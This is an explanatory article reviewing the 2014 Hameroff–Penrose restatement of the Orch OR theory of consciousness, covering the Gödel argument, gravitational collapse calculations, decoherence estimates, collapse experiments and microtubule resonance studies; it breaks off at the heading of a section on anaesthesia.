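# The 2014 review of the Orch OR theory of consciousness and its commentaries

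## What the theory says and what the journal published

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed in the mid-1990s. According to the theory, a conscious moment occurs when a quantum state spread across many microtubules collapses to a single outcome. Microtubules are the protein tubes of a cell's internal skeleton. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) restated the theory across forty pages of the journal *Physics of Life Reviews*, answered two decades of criticism and revised several parts of the theory.

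The review fills pages 39 to 78 of the March 2014 issue. The journal received the manuscript on 23 July 2013, accepted it on 5 August and put it online on 20 August, which is quick for a paper that ranges from general relativity to cell biology. Eight commentaries appeared with it. Hameroff and Penrose answered seven of them together in *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"* (2014), on pages 94 to 100. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2014) wrote the eighth, whose title calls the revised theory "not scientifically justified". It is three pages long (101 to 103), and *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014) answers it in nine (104 to 112).

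Penrose, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, had argued in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do and that the explanation must lie in new physics. When he wrote the first book, he did not yet know about microtubules and could not suggest where in the brain this physics operates. Hameroff, of the University of Arizona, had spent the 1980s modelling microtubules as tiny computers that run on classical physics, but he got stuck because extra computing power did not explain why anyone has experiences. The two teamed up in the early 1990s, each supplying what the other lacked. In their 1995 reply to the philosophers Grush and Churchland, Penrose handled the logic and physics, and Hameroff the biology. Hameroff has directed the University of Arizona's Center for Consciousness Studies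 since 2004, when he succeeded the philosopher David Chalmers, one of the theory's more careful critics.

### Neurons and microtubules

A neuron receives signals through its dendrites, the branching fibres around the cell body, and sends them along one long fibre, the axon. Signals pass between cells at junctions called synapses. In the standard account, the dendrites and cell body add up the incoming voltages, and if the sum at the base of the axon crosses a threshold, the neuron fires an all-or-none pulse. Most neuroscientists expect consciousness to arise somehow from this signalling.

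An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the combined voltage of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. Hameroff and Penrose treat one EEG pattern, gamma synchrony (coordinated activity at 30 to 90 cycles a second), as the best measurable correlate of consciousness. They stress that it comes from dendrites and cell bodies, where a neuron adds up its inputs, and that anaesthetics also act there while leaving axons largely able to fire. They therefore look for consciousness in this adding-up stage, before the neuron fires.

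Microtubules are central to the theory. Each is a tube 25 nanometres wide, and its wall usually has 13 parallel strands of the two-part protein tubulin. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Microtubules give the cell its shape, separate the chromosomes when it divides, and serve as tracks for the proteins that carry cargo. Some critics took these known functions as a reason not to look for another. Penrose (1996) replied that a structure can have more than one function, just as an elephant's nose both filters air and picks things up.

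Neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely. In axons the microtubules run in continuous parallel lines, whereas in dendrites they are short and point in mixed directions, and other proteins cross-link them. Hameroff goes beyond this anatomy and hypothesizes that the dendritic microtubules form a network that processes information, with the state of each tubulin as the unit of information.

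### Superposition and collapse

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more alternatives, such as an electron being in two places. When the system is left alone, its state changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures it, they find only one of the alternatives, at random, with probabilities that physicists can calculate. This jump to a single alternative is called the reduction, or collapse, of the state. Physicists use both rules routinely but disagree about how they fit together. A measuring instrument is made of the same kinds of particles as the thing it measures, so it should also follow the Schrödinger equation. This conflict is called the measurement problem. Schrödinger illustrated it with a cat in a box whose life depends on the decay of one atom, and which would end up both alive and dead if his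 equation alone applied.

Many physicists turn to decoherence for at least part of the answer. A system in superposition interacts with the air, water and light around it and becomes entangled with them, so that one joint quantum state describes them all. This makes the alternatives lose coherence, the fixed phase relation that quantum effects depend on. Hameroff and Penrose regard this as a practical recipe. It does not explain how one alternative becomes the real one, or where the system stops and its environment starts. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 debate with Penrose, the computer scientist Aaronson reports Penrose's view that quantum mechanics in its present form implies many parallel worlds and therefore needs changing.

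Penrose's proposed change is objective reduction, in which collapse is a physical event that happens whether or not anyone is watching. A quantum computer holds its information in qubits, units with two distinguishable states that can also be in superposition. Entangled qubits evolve together until a measurement ends the computation. In Orch OR, tubulins or pathways through them serve as the qubits, and objective reduction ends the computation without an outside measurement. Hameroff and Penrose have changed their minds about which physical property represents the qubit's states.

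### Five claims

The theory comes apart into five claims:

1. Human understanding includes something that no computation can reproduce. Penrose argues this from Gödel's theorem.
2. The non-computable ingredient enters physics when a quantum state collapses.
3. Collapse is a gravitational event, and its timing follows the Diósi–Penrose criterion.
4. Every collapse carries a flicker of primitive experience.
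5. Microtubules organise collapses into full conscious moments, and these influence whether neurons fire.

The order is roughly the one in which Penrose came to them. None of them follows logically from the one before.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system F that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. The statement Penrose uses, G(F), amounts to the assertion that F is consistent. A mathematician who trusts F to yield only truths must also accept that F is consistent, hence that G(F) is true, and so knows something that F cannot prove. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by running any algorithm that they could know to be sound. He was arguing against strong artificial intelligence, the view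 that all mental processes are computations. Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, traced the argument to a 1961 paper by the Oxford philosopher John Lucas.

The problem is with "could know", because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes, the argument fails if nobody can establish that human minds are consistent. Chalmers (1995) described this possibility in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. If a person's reasoning is some sound system F, the person can prove "if F is consistent, G(F) is true" but cannot prove that F is consistent. This inability would not be surprising, since F might be as complicated as a brain.

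Penrose had a second argument to close this gap, which most reviewers missed. He supposes that he is F. He trusts his own mathematical reasoning, so he takes F to be sound. Adding the statement "I am F", which is true by assumption, gives a larger system F′ that is also sound, so he can see that G(F′) is true. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), and he has just established it using nothing beyond F′. This contradiction means that he is not F, whatever F may be.

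Chalmers thought this far better than the first version but, with help from Daryl McCullough, found what he took to be its flaw. His example is a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence." A reasoner who is certain that he is consistent can work out that believing it would lead to contradiction, so he concludes that he does not believe it. He then sees that this conclusion is equivalent to the sentence, and so believes it. The contradiction arises without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers argues that it comes from certainty about one's own soundness, and that this is the assumption to give up.

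Penrose replied that his argument requires the reasoner to be certain only about statements of the form "this particular computation never halts". A reasoner can be sure of never erring about those without contradiction, because the self-referring sentence is not of that form. He added that mathematicians can correct ordinary mistakes, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too.

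The restriction removes Chalmers's contradiction but does not show that human beings are reasoners of the required sort. Penrose's example of a reasoner that can safely trust itself is an imaginary oracle that is right about every such statement by definition. Real mathematicians rely partly on experience. Aaronson, for example, is happy to bet on the consistency of ordinary arithmetic but has no idea about some of the more exotic axioms of set theory. A computer could guess in the same error-prone way. According to Koellner, Gödel himself claimed to have established only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human being could ever solve. Penrose needs to rule out the second possibility, and he has persuaded few people that he has. In the 2016 debate he set Gödel aside and repeated an argument he had made twenty years before, that natural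 selection could not have favoured an algorithm for proving theorems, only a general capacity to understand. Aaronson replied that arguments about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

### Collapse without an observer

Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem to quantum collapse by elimination. If understanding is non-computable and brains are physical, some physical process must be non-computable, and he looked for it where present theory is incomplete at a scale that matters to brains. The measurement problem was the only serious candidate he found. He has given reasons to expect that the finished theory of collapse will be non-computable, though in 1996 he called them "admittedly far from conclusive". His current criterion for collapse has no non-computable element, and the moment of collapse is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The non-computable part would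 lie in which alternative the collapse produces, and nobody has written down a law for that.

The gravitational claim stands on firmer ground, because it comes with a formula. In general relativity mass curves space-time. An object in a superposition of two places would therefore put space-time itself into a superposition of two shapes, and Penrose argues that such a state is unstable. Its average lifetime is

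τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. For a rigid object, E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. More mass means a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. On Hameroff and Penrose's estimates an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, and a ten-kilogram cat for less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Lajos Diósi had arrived at a similar rule earlier, without the argument from general relativity. The same formula fixes how many tubulins a conscious moment would need.

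Some early quantum physicists, including Eugene Wigner, suggested that consciousness causes collapse, so the cat stays both alive and dead until a conscious observer looks. In Orch OR, gravity causes collapse, and a sufficiently organised collapse amounts to consciousness. People still confuse the two ideas. In a well-known criticism, Koch and Hepp imagined someone who views a superposed cat with one eye while a stream of images distracts the other, and asked where in that person's brain the collapse would happen. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the cat would have been definitely dead or definitely alive long before anyone looked. They add that the view under attack is "precisely the opposite" of theirs, and they are plainly right about that.

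### Experience as a basic ingredient

Since the theory doesn't need an observer to cause collapse, it has to place experience elsewhere, and it holds that a little experience occurs everywhere. Hameroff and Penrose introduce this idea by dividing opinion on consciousness into three views. View A, which they call the prevalent scientific one, is that consciousness arose by conventional physical processes as brains evolved and has no special place in the laws of nature. View B is that consciousness is a quality outside physical law that has always been in the universe; they put Descartes, religious belief, idealism and panpsychism here. View C, their own, is that consciousness results from discrete physical events that have always occurred, under laws not yet fully understood, and that biology evolved a way to orchestrate them. They see a forerunner in the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead,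 who thought of mental activity as a succession of "occasions", most of them dull.

The division presents view C somewhat too favorably. It groups panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter has some degree of mind, with religion under B, although C attributes a trace of experience to every collapse, including those in rocks. Later in the review, the authors admit they have some points in common with B.

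They call these traces proto-conscious. Proto-conscious events carry no information or meaning, and they take them to be irreducible features of the world, perhaps as basic as mass, spin or charge. They assert this without deriving it from τ ≈ ħ/E_G, which contains no term for experience, and they offer the connection as a suggestion. Chalmers had asked in 1995 why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations do. Penrose conceded that his proposal might not bring an answer much closer, and hoped that a future physics would look so different that mind would seem less foreign to it. Physicists accept charge as basic because equations that contain it predict how particles will move. Proto-experience has so far added no prediction to those of the collapse rule, which weakens the defence that every theory takes something as basic.

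### Microtubules, and which claims depend on which

On this account, nearly all collapses involve entanglement with surrounding matter and don't amount to anything we would call a mind. Hameroff and Penrose set two conditions for a real conscious moment. The superposition must be organised, carrying information and computing with it. It must also stay isolated until its own mass causes the collapse, because entanglement with the surroundings would trigger the collapse early and mask any non-random choice with noise.

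They propose that microtubules in dendrites and cell bodies meet both conditions. Signals arriving at the synapses set the states of the tubulins. While the neuron adds up its inputs, a superposition builds up across many microtubules and spreads to neighbouring neurons, perhaps through gap junctions, pores that connect the interiors of adjacent cells. When the superposition collapses, at about time τ, a moment of experience occurs and the tubulins settle into definite states that affect whether the neuron fires. The cycle might repeat about forty times a second, though in 2014 they preferred to explain that rhythm as a beat between much faster vibrations. They cite recordings by Naundorf and colleagues, in which the firing threshold of cortical neurons varied from one pulse to the next, as a sign that something inside the cell affects firing. Evidence from microtubule resonances and anaesthesia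 also bears on this biological claim.

Chalmers wrote that a reader unconvinced by the Gödel argument has little reason to accept the rest of the theory. Penrose disagreed because he saw independent grounds for the physics and the biology, and he is right about the theory's structure. Gravity may collapse superpositions even if human thought is entirely computable, and physicists can look for the effect with a small crystal and no brain. If microtubules turn out to be too warm and wet for quantum computing, that won't affect the Gödel argument. A 2026 survey, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a 2025 paper by supporters of the theory, acknowledges that entanglement of microtubules across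 neurons "has yet to be proven".

The theory's biology could also be right even if its physics is wrong. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, defends the general hypothesis that consciousness is a collective quantum state of microtubules, of which Orch OR is one specific version. Hameroff (2014), in a memoir from the same year as the review, judged the biology largely correct but said the link to space-time geometry still had to be validated. The gravitational claim could also fail only in part. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agreed that radiation measurements had refuted one variant of the theory, but pointed out that nobody had ever advocated it.

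Because of this independence, an experiment that found quantum coherence in microtubules would not show whether collapse feels like anything, or whether it is computable. Penrose's argument for non-computability covers only understanding. In 1996, he presented it as his opinion that the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn also needs non-computable physics.

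## The calculations: how much matter, for how long

Anyone can check part of the theory's biology with the formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G. Given τ, the time a conscious moment takes to form, the formula yields E_G, the gravitational self-energy the superposition must have, and from that the number of tubulins can be calculated. Hameroff and Penrose set τ at 25 milliseconds, the interval between peaks of a gamma rhythm of 40 cycles a second (40 hertz).

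### Counting the tubulins

Dividing ħ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) by 0.025 seconds gives an E_G of about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. The next step is to calculate how much of this energy a single tubulin can supply.

Nearly all the mass of an atom sits in its nucleus, so Hameroff and Penrose treat a tubulin as a collection of carbon nuclei. Each is in two places at once, about 2.5 femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). They expect a shift of this size when electrons nearby move by a nanometre. For one nucleus of mass m and radius a, also taken as 2.5 femtometres, the self-energy is roughly

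E ≈ Gm²/a

where G is the gravitational constant. A carbon nucleus weighs 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so E comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, and reaching E_G takes 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,200 carbon atoms. The answer is therefore about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, against the 2 × 10¹⁰ in the review. A factor of two hardly matters in estimates that Hameroff and Penrose themselves call "extremely rough".

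Hameroff and Penrose also considered displacing the protein as one smooth ball, but this yields tens of thousands of times less energy, which is why the nuclei dominate the sum. The nuclei are so far apart, compared with the distance each one moves, that their energies add up. Doubling the number of tubulins therefore halves the lifetime, and 10⁹ tubulins would collapse in half a second. Hameroff and Penrose mention Tibetan monks whose gamma rhythm runs at 80 hertz and whose experience may be more intense, and infer that an 80-hertz moment involves twice as much brain as a 40-hertz one. They add that √2 times as much might be more appropriate, but that factor does not fit their own figures.

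To get from tubulins to neurons, they assume that 0.1% of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins take part. That makes a million per neuron, so 20,000 neurons are needed. This falls within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons that other neuroscientists had estimated for the groups of cells behind a perception. But the 0.1% is a free choice, and they defend it only by remarking that superconductors also need just a small fraction of their components to be coherent. The number of neurons needed would be 20 if every tubulin took part, and 20 million if one in a million did. An earlier paper, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński's *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, assumed a share of 10%, but its figures imply only 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, so it also gives a million participating tubulins per neuron.

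Danko Georgiev objected that there are not enough tubulins for the theory to work. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the required fraction may be small, and that other versions of the theory involve far more tubulins. Their reply is sufficient for the 25-millisecond version, which needs 2 × 10¹⁰ of the brain's roughly 10²⁰ tubulins. It is harder to determine whether that many tubulins can share one quantum state.

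### So small an energy

Tuszyński and colleagues objected that the gravitational energy, E_G, is far too weak to influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose replied with an E_G of about 10⁻²⁹ joules, or 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts. This contradicts their own formula, which gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts for collapse after 25 milliseconds. An E_G as large as theirs would cause collapse within about ten microseconds. They also give the thermal energy of the surroundings as 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, which would be right at about one degree above absolute zero. At body temperature it is 0.027 electronvolts. The thermal energy is therefore about a trillion times E_G, rather than the million times their figures suggest.

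These slips do not affect their reply. They say that E_G is an uncertainty in energy whose only role is to set the lifetime of the superposition, so it does not drive anything. The alternatives already have almost the same energy, so the collapse can select one without supplying any. A large E_G would be a problem, because collapses would then noticeably violate conservation of energy.

I find no fault in this as an account of the collapse rule, but it doesn't address the effects of heat. If two states of a tubulin have equal energy, thermal motion can switch the protein between them, and the state selected by gravitational collapse would be lost before it could affect the neuron's firing. For the theory to work, the tubulins must be well shielded both before the collapse and for some time after it.

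### Brain rhythms as beats

In the 1990s version, each peak of the gamma rhythm was a collapse. This had two weaknesses. The superposition had to survive for 25 milliseconds in warm tissue, and a steady 40-hertz rhythm was hard to explain because τ is only an average, so the collapses would come at irregular intervals. If they follow the law of radioactive decay with a mean of 25 milliseconds, a third of the gaps will be shorter than 10 milliseconds and about one in seven will be longer than 50.

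The 2014 review has a new proposal. When two musical notes are almost the same pitch, the listener hears a slow throb at the difference between their frequencies. Quantum states can do something similar. A state of definite energy E oscillates at the frequency f = E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Suppose that a system is in an equal superposition of two such states, with frequencies f₁ and f₂. In the simplest case, the amplitude for finding it in one of two locations is the sum of the two oscillations, and squaring this amplitude gives the probability

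P(t) = ½[1 + cos 2π(f₁ − f₂)t]

The probability oscillates only at the difference between the two fast frequencies. In Hameroff and Penrose's example, vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz give a beat of 40 hertz. They took the megahertz scale from reported resonances in microtubules.

On this proposal coherence need last only about a ten-millionth of a second, and the rhythm is regular because the difference in energy fixes it. Hameroff and Penrose kept the idea in a later update of the review. The price is a much larger superposition, since a shorter τ needs a larger E_G. Scaling up from their 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins at 25 milliseconds gives:

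| Lifetime τ | E_G (joules) | Tubulins | Neurons, if 0.1% of tubulins take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 1 microsecond | 10⁻²⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10 nanoseconds | 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

For a τ of 10 nanoseconds, Hameroff and Penrose quote 10¹⁸ tubulins in 10⁹ neurons, one percent of the brain. That is 10⁹ tubulins per neuron, or every tubulin in the cell. With the 0.1% share of each neuron's tubulins they used earlier, 10¹⁸ tubulins would require 10¹² neurons, ten times as many as the brain has. Even the smaller number in the table takes up half the brain.

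A τ of 10 nanoseconds also conflicts with the proposal's condition that τ be much longer than one period of the fast vibration. At 10 megahertz, a period lasts 100 nanoseconds (the review gives 10). A τ of at least a microsecond would fit better and would need only 0.5% of the brain's neurons, but coherence would then have to last at least ten times longer than the claimed ten-millionth of a second.

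The superposition's short lifetime also poses a problem for the beat. In 10⁻⁷ seconds, two vibrations 40 hertz apart drift out of step by four millionths of a cycle. The frequency of a state that lasts so short a time is uncertain by more than a megahertz, so a difference of 40 hertz can't be distinguished from one of 4 or 400 while the state lasts. Hameroff and Penrose answer that the beat outlasts the superposition. They extend the collapse rule so that the quantum oscillation becomes a classical one at the beat frequency, and the collapse determines only its phase, the point in the cycle at which it starts.

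They call this added postulate tentative, and they name no structure that would sustain a classical oscillation at 40 hertz. The difference between the two fast frequencies, four parts in a million, would also have to stay the same throughout the tissue. They compare the many oscillations to violinists who play the same note out of phase, but in gamma synchrony large numbers of neurons oscillate in time with each other, so something else would have to align the oscillations.

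### How long can coherence last?

The best-known criticism of the theory's numbers is in the physicist Max Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). Tegmark considered a kink, a place where the electrical polarisation of a microtubule reverses, travelling along the tube. If the kink is in two places at once, the force on an ion in the surrounding fluid is different for each place, so the ion's motion soon becomes correlated with the kink's position, which destroys the coherence. He took the kink's charge to be about a thousand electron charges and the two places to be at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. The nearest ion alone would then end the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

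A kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short microtubule, and thoughts take a hundredth of a second or more. Tegmark argued that no plausible change to his assumptions could raise his estimate of how long quantum coherence lasts to either of these times. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical survey by physicists, called his estimate conservative.

Hagan and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed superposed kinks. In Orch OR the nuclei are displaced by femtometres, seven orders of magnitude less than Tegmark assumed, and his formula gives longer coherence times for smaller displacements. They also replaced the kink's charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin, whose separated positive and negative charges disturb distant ions less, and accounted for how water weakens electric forces. They calculated a coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The 2014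 review reports it as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds "or longer", ten times the values in their paper.

They were right that Tegmark had calculated the wrong superposition, but their own estimate of 10⁻⁴ seconds is unreliable. It uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one joint state, and each adds another way for the superposition to leave a record in its surroundings. In Tegmark's formula, the coherence time is inversely proportional to the number of displaced charges. Even if it fell only with the square root of the number of tubulins, 10⁻⁴ seconds would become less than 10⁻⁹ seconds.

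Hagan and colleagues also raise two objections to Tegmark that apply equally to their own calculation. His formula and their corrected version both predict, absurdly, that coherence times get shorter as matter gets colder. The derivation also assumes that decoherence is much faster than the system's own motion, which fails for a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ seconds. A formula used outside its valid range cannot establish either a short or a long coherence time. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a recalculation from 2004, disputed their arithmetic and arrived at 10⁻⁹ seconds for one kind of interaction and 10⁻¹⁶ for another.

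None of these estimates reaches 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues reached 10 to 100 milliseconds only by supposing that a gel of actin, another protein of the cell's skeleton, periodically encases bundles of microtubules and keeps ions away. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose called the gel a moot point, because they believed experiments had shown coherence without it. This makes the beat proposal more important to them than its tentative wording suggests. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still lists coherence in a warm, noisy brain as a key challenge for the theory.

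### Testing the collapse rule

These calculations assume that gravity collapses superpositions after a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G. The direct test is to put a small object in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal cube 10 micrometres across, displaced by about the diameter of an atomic nucleus for seconds or perhaps minutes. Such a cube weighs a few billionths of a gram, about as much as 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Physicists have not yet managed this with a crystal, but the theory requires the brain to routinely sustain superpositions of similar mass, though for less time.

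An indirect test is possible if collapse also makes matter jitter. Diósi had turned the lifetime formula into a full theory of motion, in which collapse is a continuous random process that slightly jitters every particle. Charged particles emit radiation when they jitter, and the amount depends on R₀, the length over which the theory smears out each particle's mass. Without smearing, the self-energy would be infinite. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation.

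Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where rock overhead blocks most cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, against 506 expected from ordinary radioactivity, not a compelling excess. They concluded that R₀ must be larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Following Penrose, the natural choice for R₀ is the quantum spread of a nucleus in the crystal, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. By the formula in their analysis, that value would have produced more than 140,000 events.

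Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues (2022) applied this result to consciousness in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, published in *Physics of Life Reviews*, the journal that had printed the review. They kept τ at 25 milliseconds and used the larger R₀. Smearing the nuclei weakens E_G, so the superposition needs more of them. It would take 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, millions of times more neurons than a brain contains. They judged Orch OR "highly implausible" when based on the simplest gravitational collapse model.

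The number is easy to reproduce. When a ball of radius R moves by a distance s much smaller than R, its two positions almost coincide, so the self-energy drops to about Gm²s²/(2R³). If R is 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres and s is 2.5 femtometres, each nucleus contributes 2 × 10¹³ times less than in the review's sum, and the number of tubulins required rises from 2 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10²³.

McQueen objected in the same journal in 2023 that this variant had no advocates, since Hameroff and Penrose had never adopted Diósi's theory of motion. Penrose thinks of collapse as instantaneous. He avoids the radiation by making collapse act backwards in time, so that the particle was in one place all along and is never jolted. McQueen admits that this idea lacks exact mathematics, but he thinks it reasonable to wait for better concepts, given the trouble that existing ones have caused.

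Later searches tightened the limit without changing the argument. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports that a search using a xenon detector built to find dark matter raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. This raises the tubulin count on Diósi's theory by another factor of nearly 600. But Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, now state in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". The experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's random jitter with Penrose's choice of R₀. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model of gravitational collapse with no jitter and no radiation, to which these limits do not apply.

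So McQueen was right about the radiation. The spread of the nuclei is a problem even if collapse emits no radiation. The review's calculation treats each nucleus as a hard ball 2.5 femtometres in radius. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge a "large uncertainty" about how smeared out the nuclei are, but use the smallest spread. In cold germanium the spread is 2,000 times larger, and nuclei in a warm protein are unlikely to be held more tightly. With a spread of 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, three times as many as the whole brain contains.

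Fewer tubulins would be needed if the nuclei moved further. If they shifted by as much as they are spread out, about 10¹⁴ tubulins would be enough, or 10⁸ neurons at the 0.1% share. But this shift is 2,000 times larger than the one Hameroff and Penrose expect the electrons to cause, and it makes the coherence time in Hagan and colleagues' formula 2,000 times shorter.

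## The experiments: microtubule vibrations and anaesthetics

By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose believed that experiments had settled how long a microtubule stays coherent, a question that calculation could not settle. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group at the National Institute for Materials Science in Tsukuba, Japan, had passed electric currents through single microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose named the resulting effect "Bandyopadhyay coherence" and saw it as "clear evidence for coherent microtubule quantum states at brain temperature".

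### Currents through single microtubules

The group published two papers in 2013. *Atomic water channel controlling remarkable properties of a single brain microtubule* (Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) is the longer one. The researchers bought purified tubulin from pig brain and let it assemble at about body temperature. They added paclitaxel, a cancer drug that stops microtubules from falling apart, and obtained tubes 4 to 20 micrometres long. They then put drops of the solution on silicon chips and grew gold electrodes 200 nanometres wide across individual tubes.

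The group used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures the tiny current between a sharp tip and a surface. They found that a single tubulin is an insulator and that a whole microtubule conducts about 1,000 times better. When they drew the water out of the microtubules' hollow core under vacuum, the microtubules became insulators too.

Next they applied alternating current, raised its frequency from 1 kilohertz into the gigahertz range, and looked for frequencies at which the signal passed with little loss. Alternating current can cross the gap between electrodes even when nothing in it conducts, so they used three different circuits, one of them designed to cancel effects at the contacts, and kept only the transmission peaks that appeared in all three. There were eight, at 12, 20, 22, 30, 101, 113, 185 and 204 megahertz, and none in microtubules without their water.

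Hameroff and Penrose describe resonances in the kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz ranges and single out one at 8.9 megahertz. All eight peaks the article lists are in the megahertz range, and the feature closest to 8.9 megahertz in its main text is a dip in transmission loss at 9.8 megahertz.

The shorter paper, *Multi-level memory-switching properties of a single brain microtubule* (Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), is about memory. The team measured the resistance of about 100 devices over four years. Most had a direct-current resistance of either 1 to 10 million ohms or about 300 million ohms, and a far lower resistance to alternating current at 1 megahertz. An ordinary capacitor also passes alternating current more easily, so this drop is not evidence of quantum conduction. Voltage pulses put a microtubule into one of many distinct conducting states, which a later pulse could read.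 That fits Hameroff's 1980s idea that microtubules act as classical computers. The paper reports no resonance frequencies or coherence times.

### From resonance to coherence

Hameroff and Penrose obtain coherence times by taking one period of each resonance. A megahertz resonance becomes 10⁻⁷ seconds, and a 10-kilohertz one becomes 10⁻⁴ seconds. But a resonance frequency only gives the speed of an oscillation. How long the oscillation keeps its phase depends on how narrow the peak is, roughly

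t ≈ 1/(πΔf)

where Δf is the width of the peak at half its height. A peak at 10 megahertz that is 1 megahertz wide corresponds to 3 × 10⁻⁷ seconds, and one that is 10 kilohertz wide to 3 × 10⁻⁵ seconds. Hameroff and Penrose cite no widths. By their method the 50-hertz hum of a mains cable would be coherent for 20 milliseconds, nearly as long as one of their conscious moments.

A long-lasting oscillation may be entirely classical, like that of a guitar string. Quantum theory lets an oscillator gain or lose energy only in steps of hf, where h is Planck's constant and f is the frequency. At 10 megahertz, each step is 6.6 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, and the thermal energy at body temperature is about 650,000 times larger. Unless something isolates the oscillator from its surroundings, heat adds and removes hundreds of thousands of steps at random, which destroys any quantum behaviour. To demonstrate a quantum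 state, an experimenter would have to show interference between two alternatives, or entanglement, and Sahu and colleagues showed neither. They described the tubulins as "coherently vibrating", based on maps of scattered laser light, but at the end of the paper they listed coherence among subjects for future study.

The phrase "at brain temperature" also needs qualifying. The group took several of its electrical measurements at 71 to 77 kelvin, about −200 °C, and one temperature sweep stopped at 300 kelvin, ten degrees below body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose are also inconsistent about length. They say that conductance increases with the microtubule's length, which they take as a sign of quantum mechanisms, but fourteen pages later they say that the effect hardly depends on length. Sahu and colleagues found that the transmitted power did not depend on length.

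There is little evidence from other laboratories. Hameroff and Penrose cite Jiří Pokorný's group in Prague, which detected megahertz emissions from living cells and attributed them to microtubules, but that was a different experiment, on whole cells. In *Orch OR*, a later account of the evidence, Hameroff extends the range of the resonances down to hertz and up to terahertz, and again credits only Bandyopadhyay's group.

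### Photosynthesis as a precedent

Hameroff and Penrose pointed to photosynthesis to argue that warm quantum states are plausible. A plant protein absorbs light in one place and delivers the energy to another. In 2007 Engel and colleagues reported signs that this energy travels as a wave, along several routes at once. Hameroff and Penrose argued that the pigments involved resemble the aromatic rings in tubulin, which are flat rings of atoms whose outer electrons spread over the whole ring.

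This comparison has become less convincing. Even in the 2007 experiment, which used proteins cooled to 77 kelvin, the oscillations lasted less than 10⁻¹² seconds. Many spectroscopists now attribute the longest-lasting oscillations to molecular vibrations and estimate that electronic coherence lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds at room temperature. This is a millionth of the 10⁻⁷ seconds in the beat-frequency proposal. Photosynthesis does show that a protein can use a brief quantum effect at warm temperatures, but a plant needs the effect only for as long as the energy takes to move a few nanometres. Hameroff still lists photosynthesis first among his supporting evidence.

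### The argument from anaesthesia

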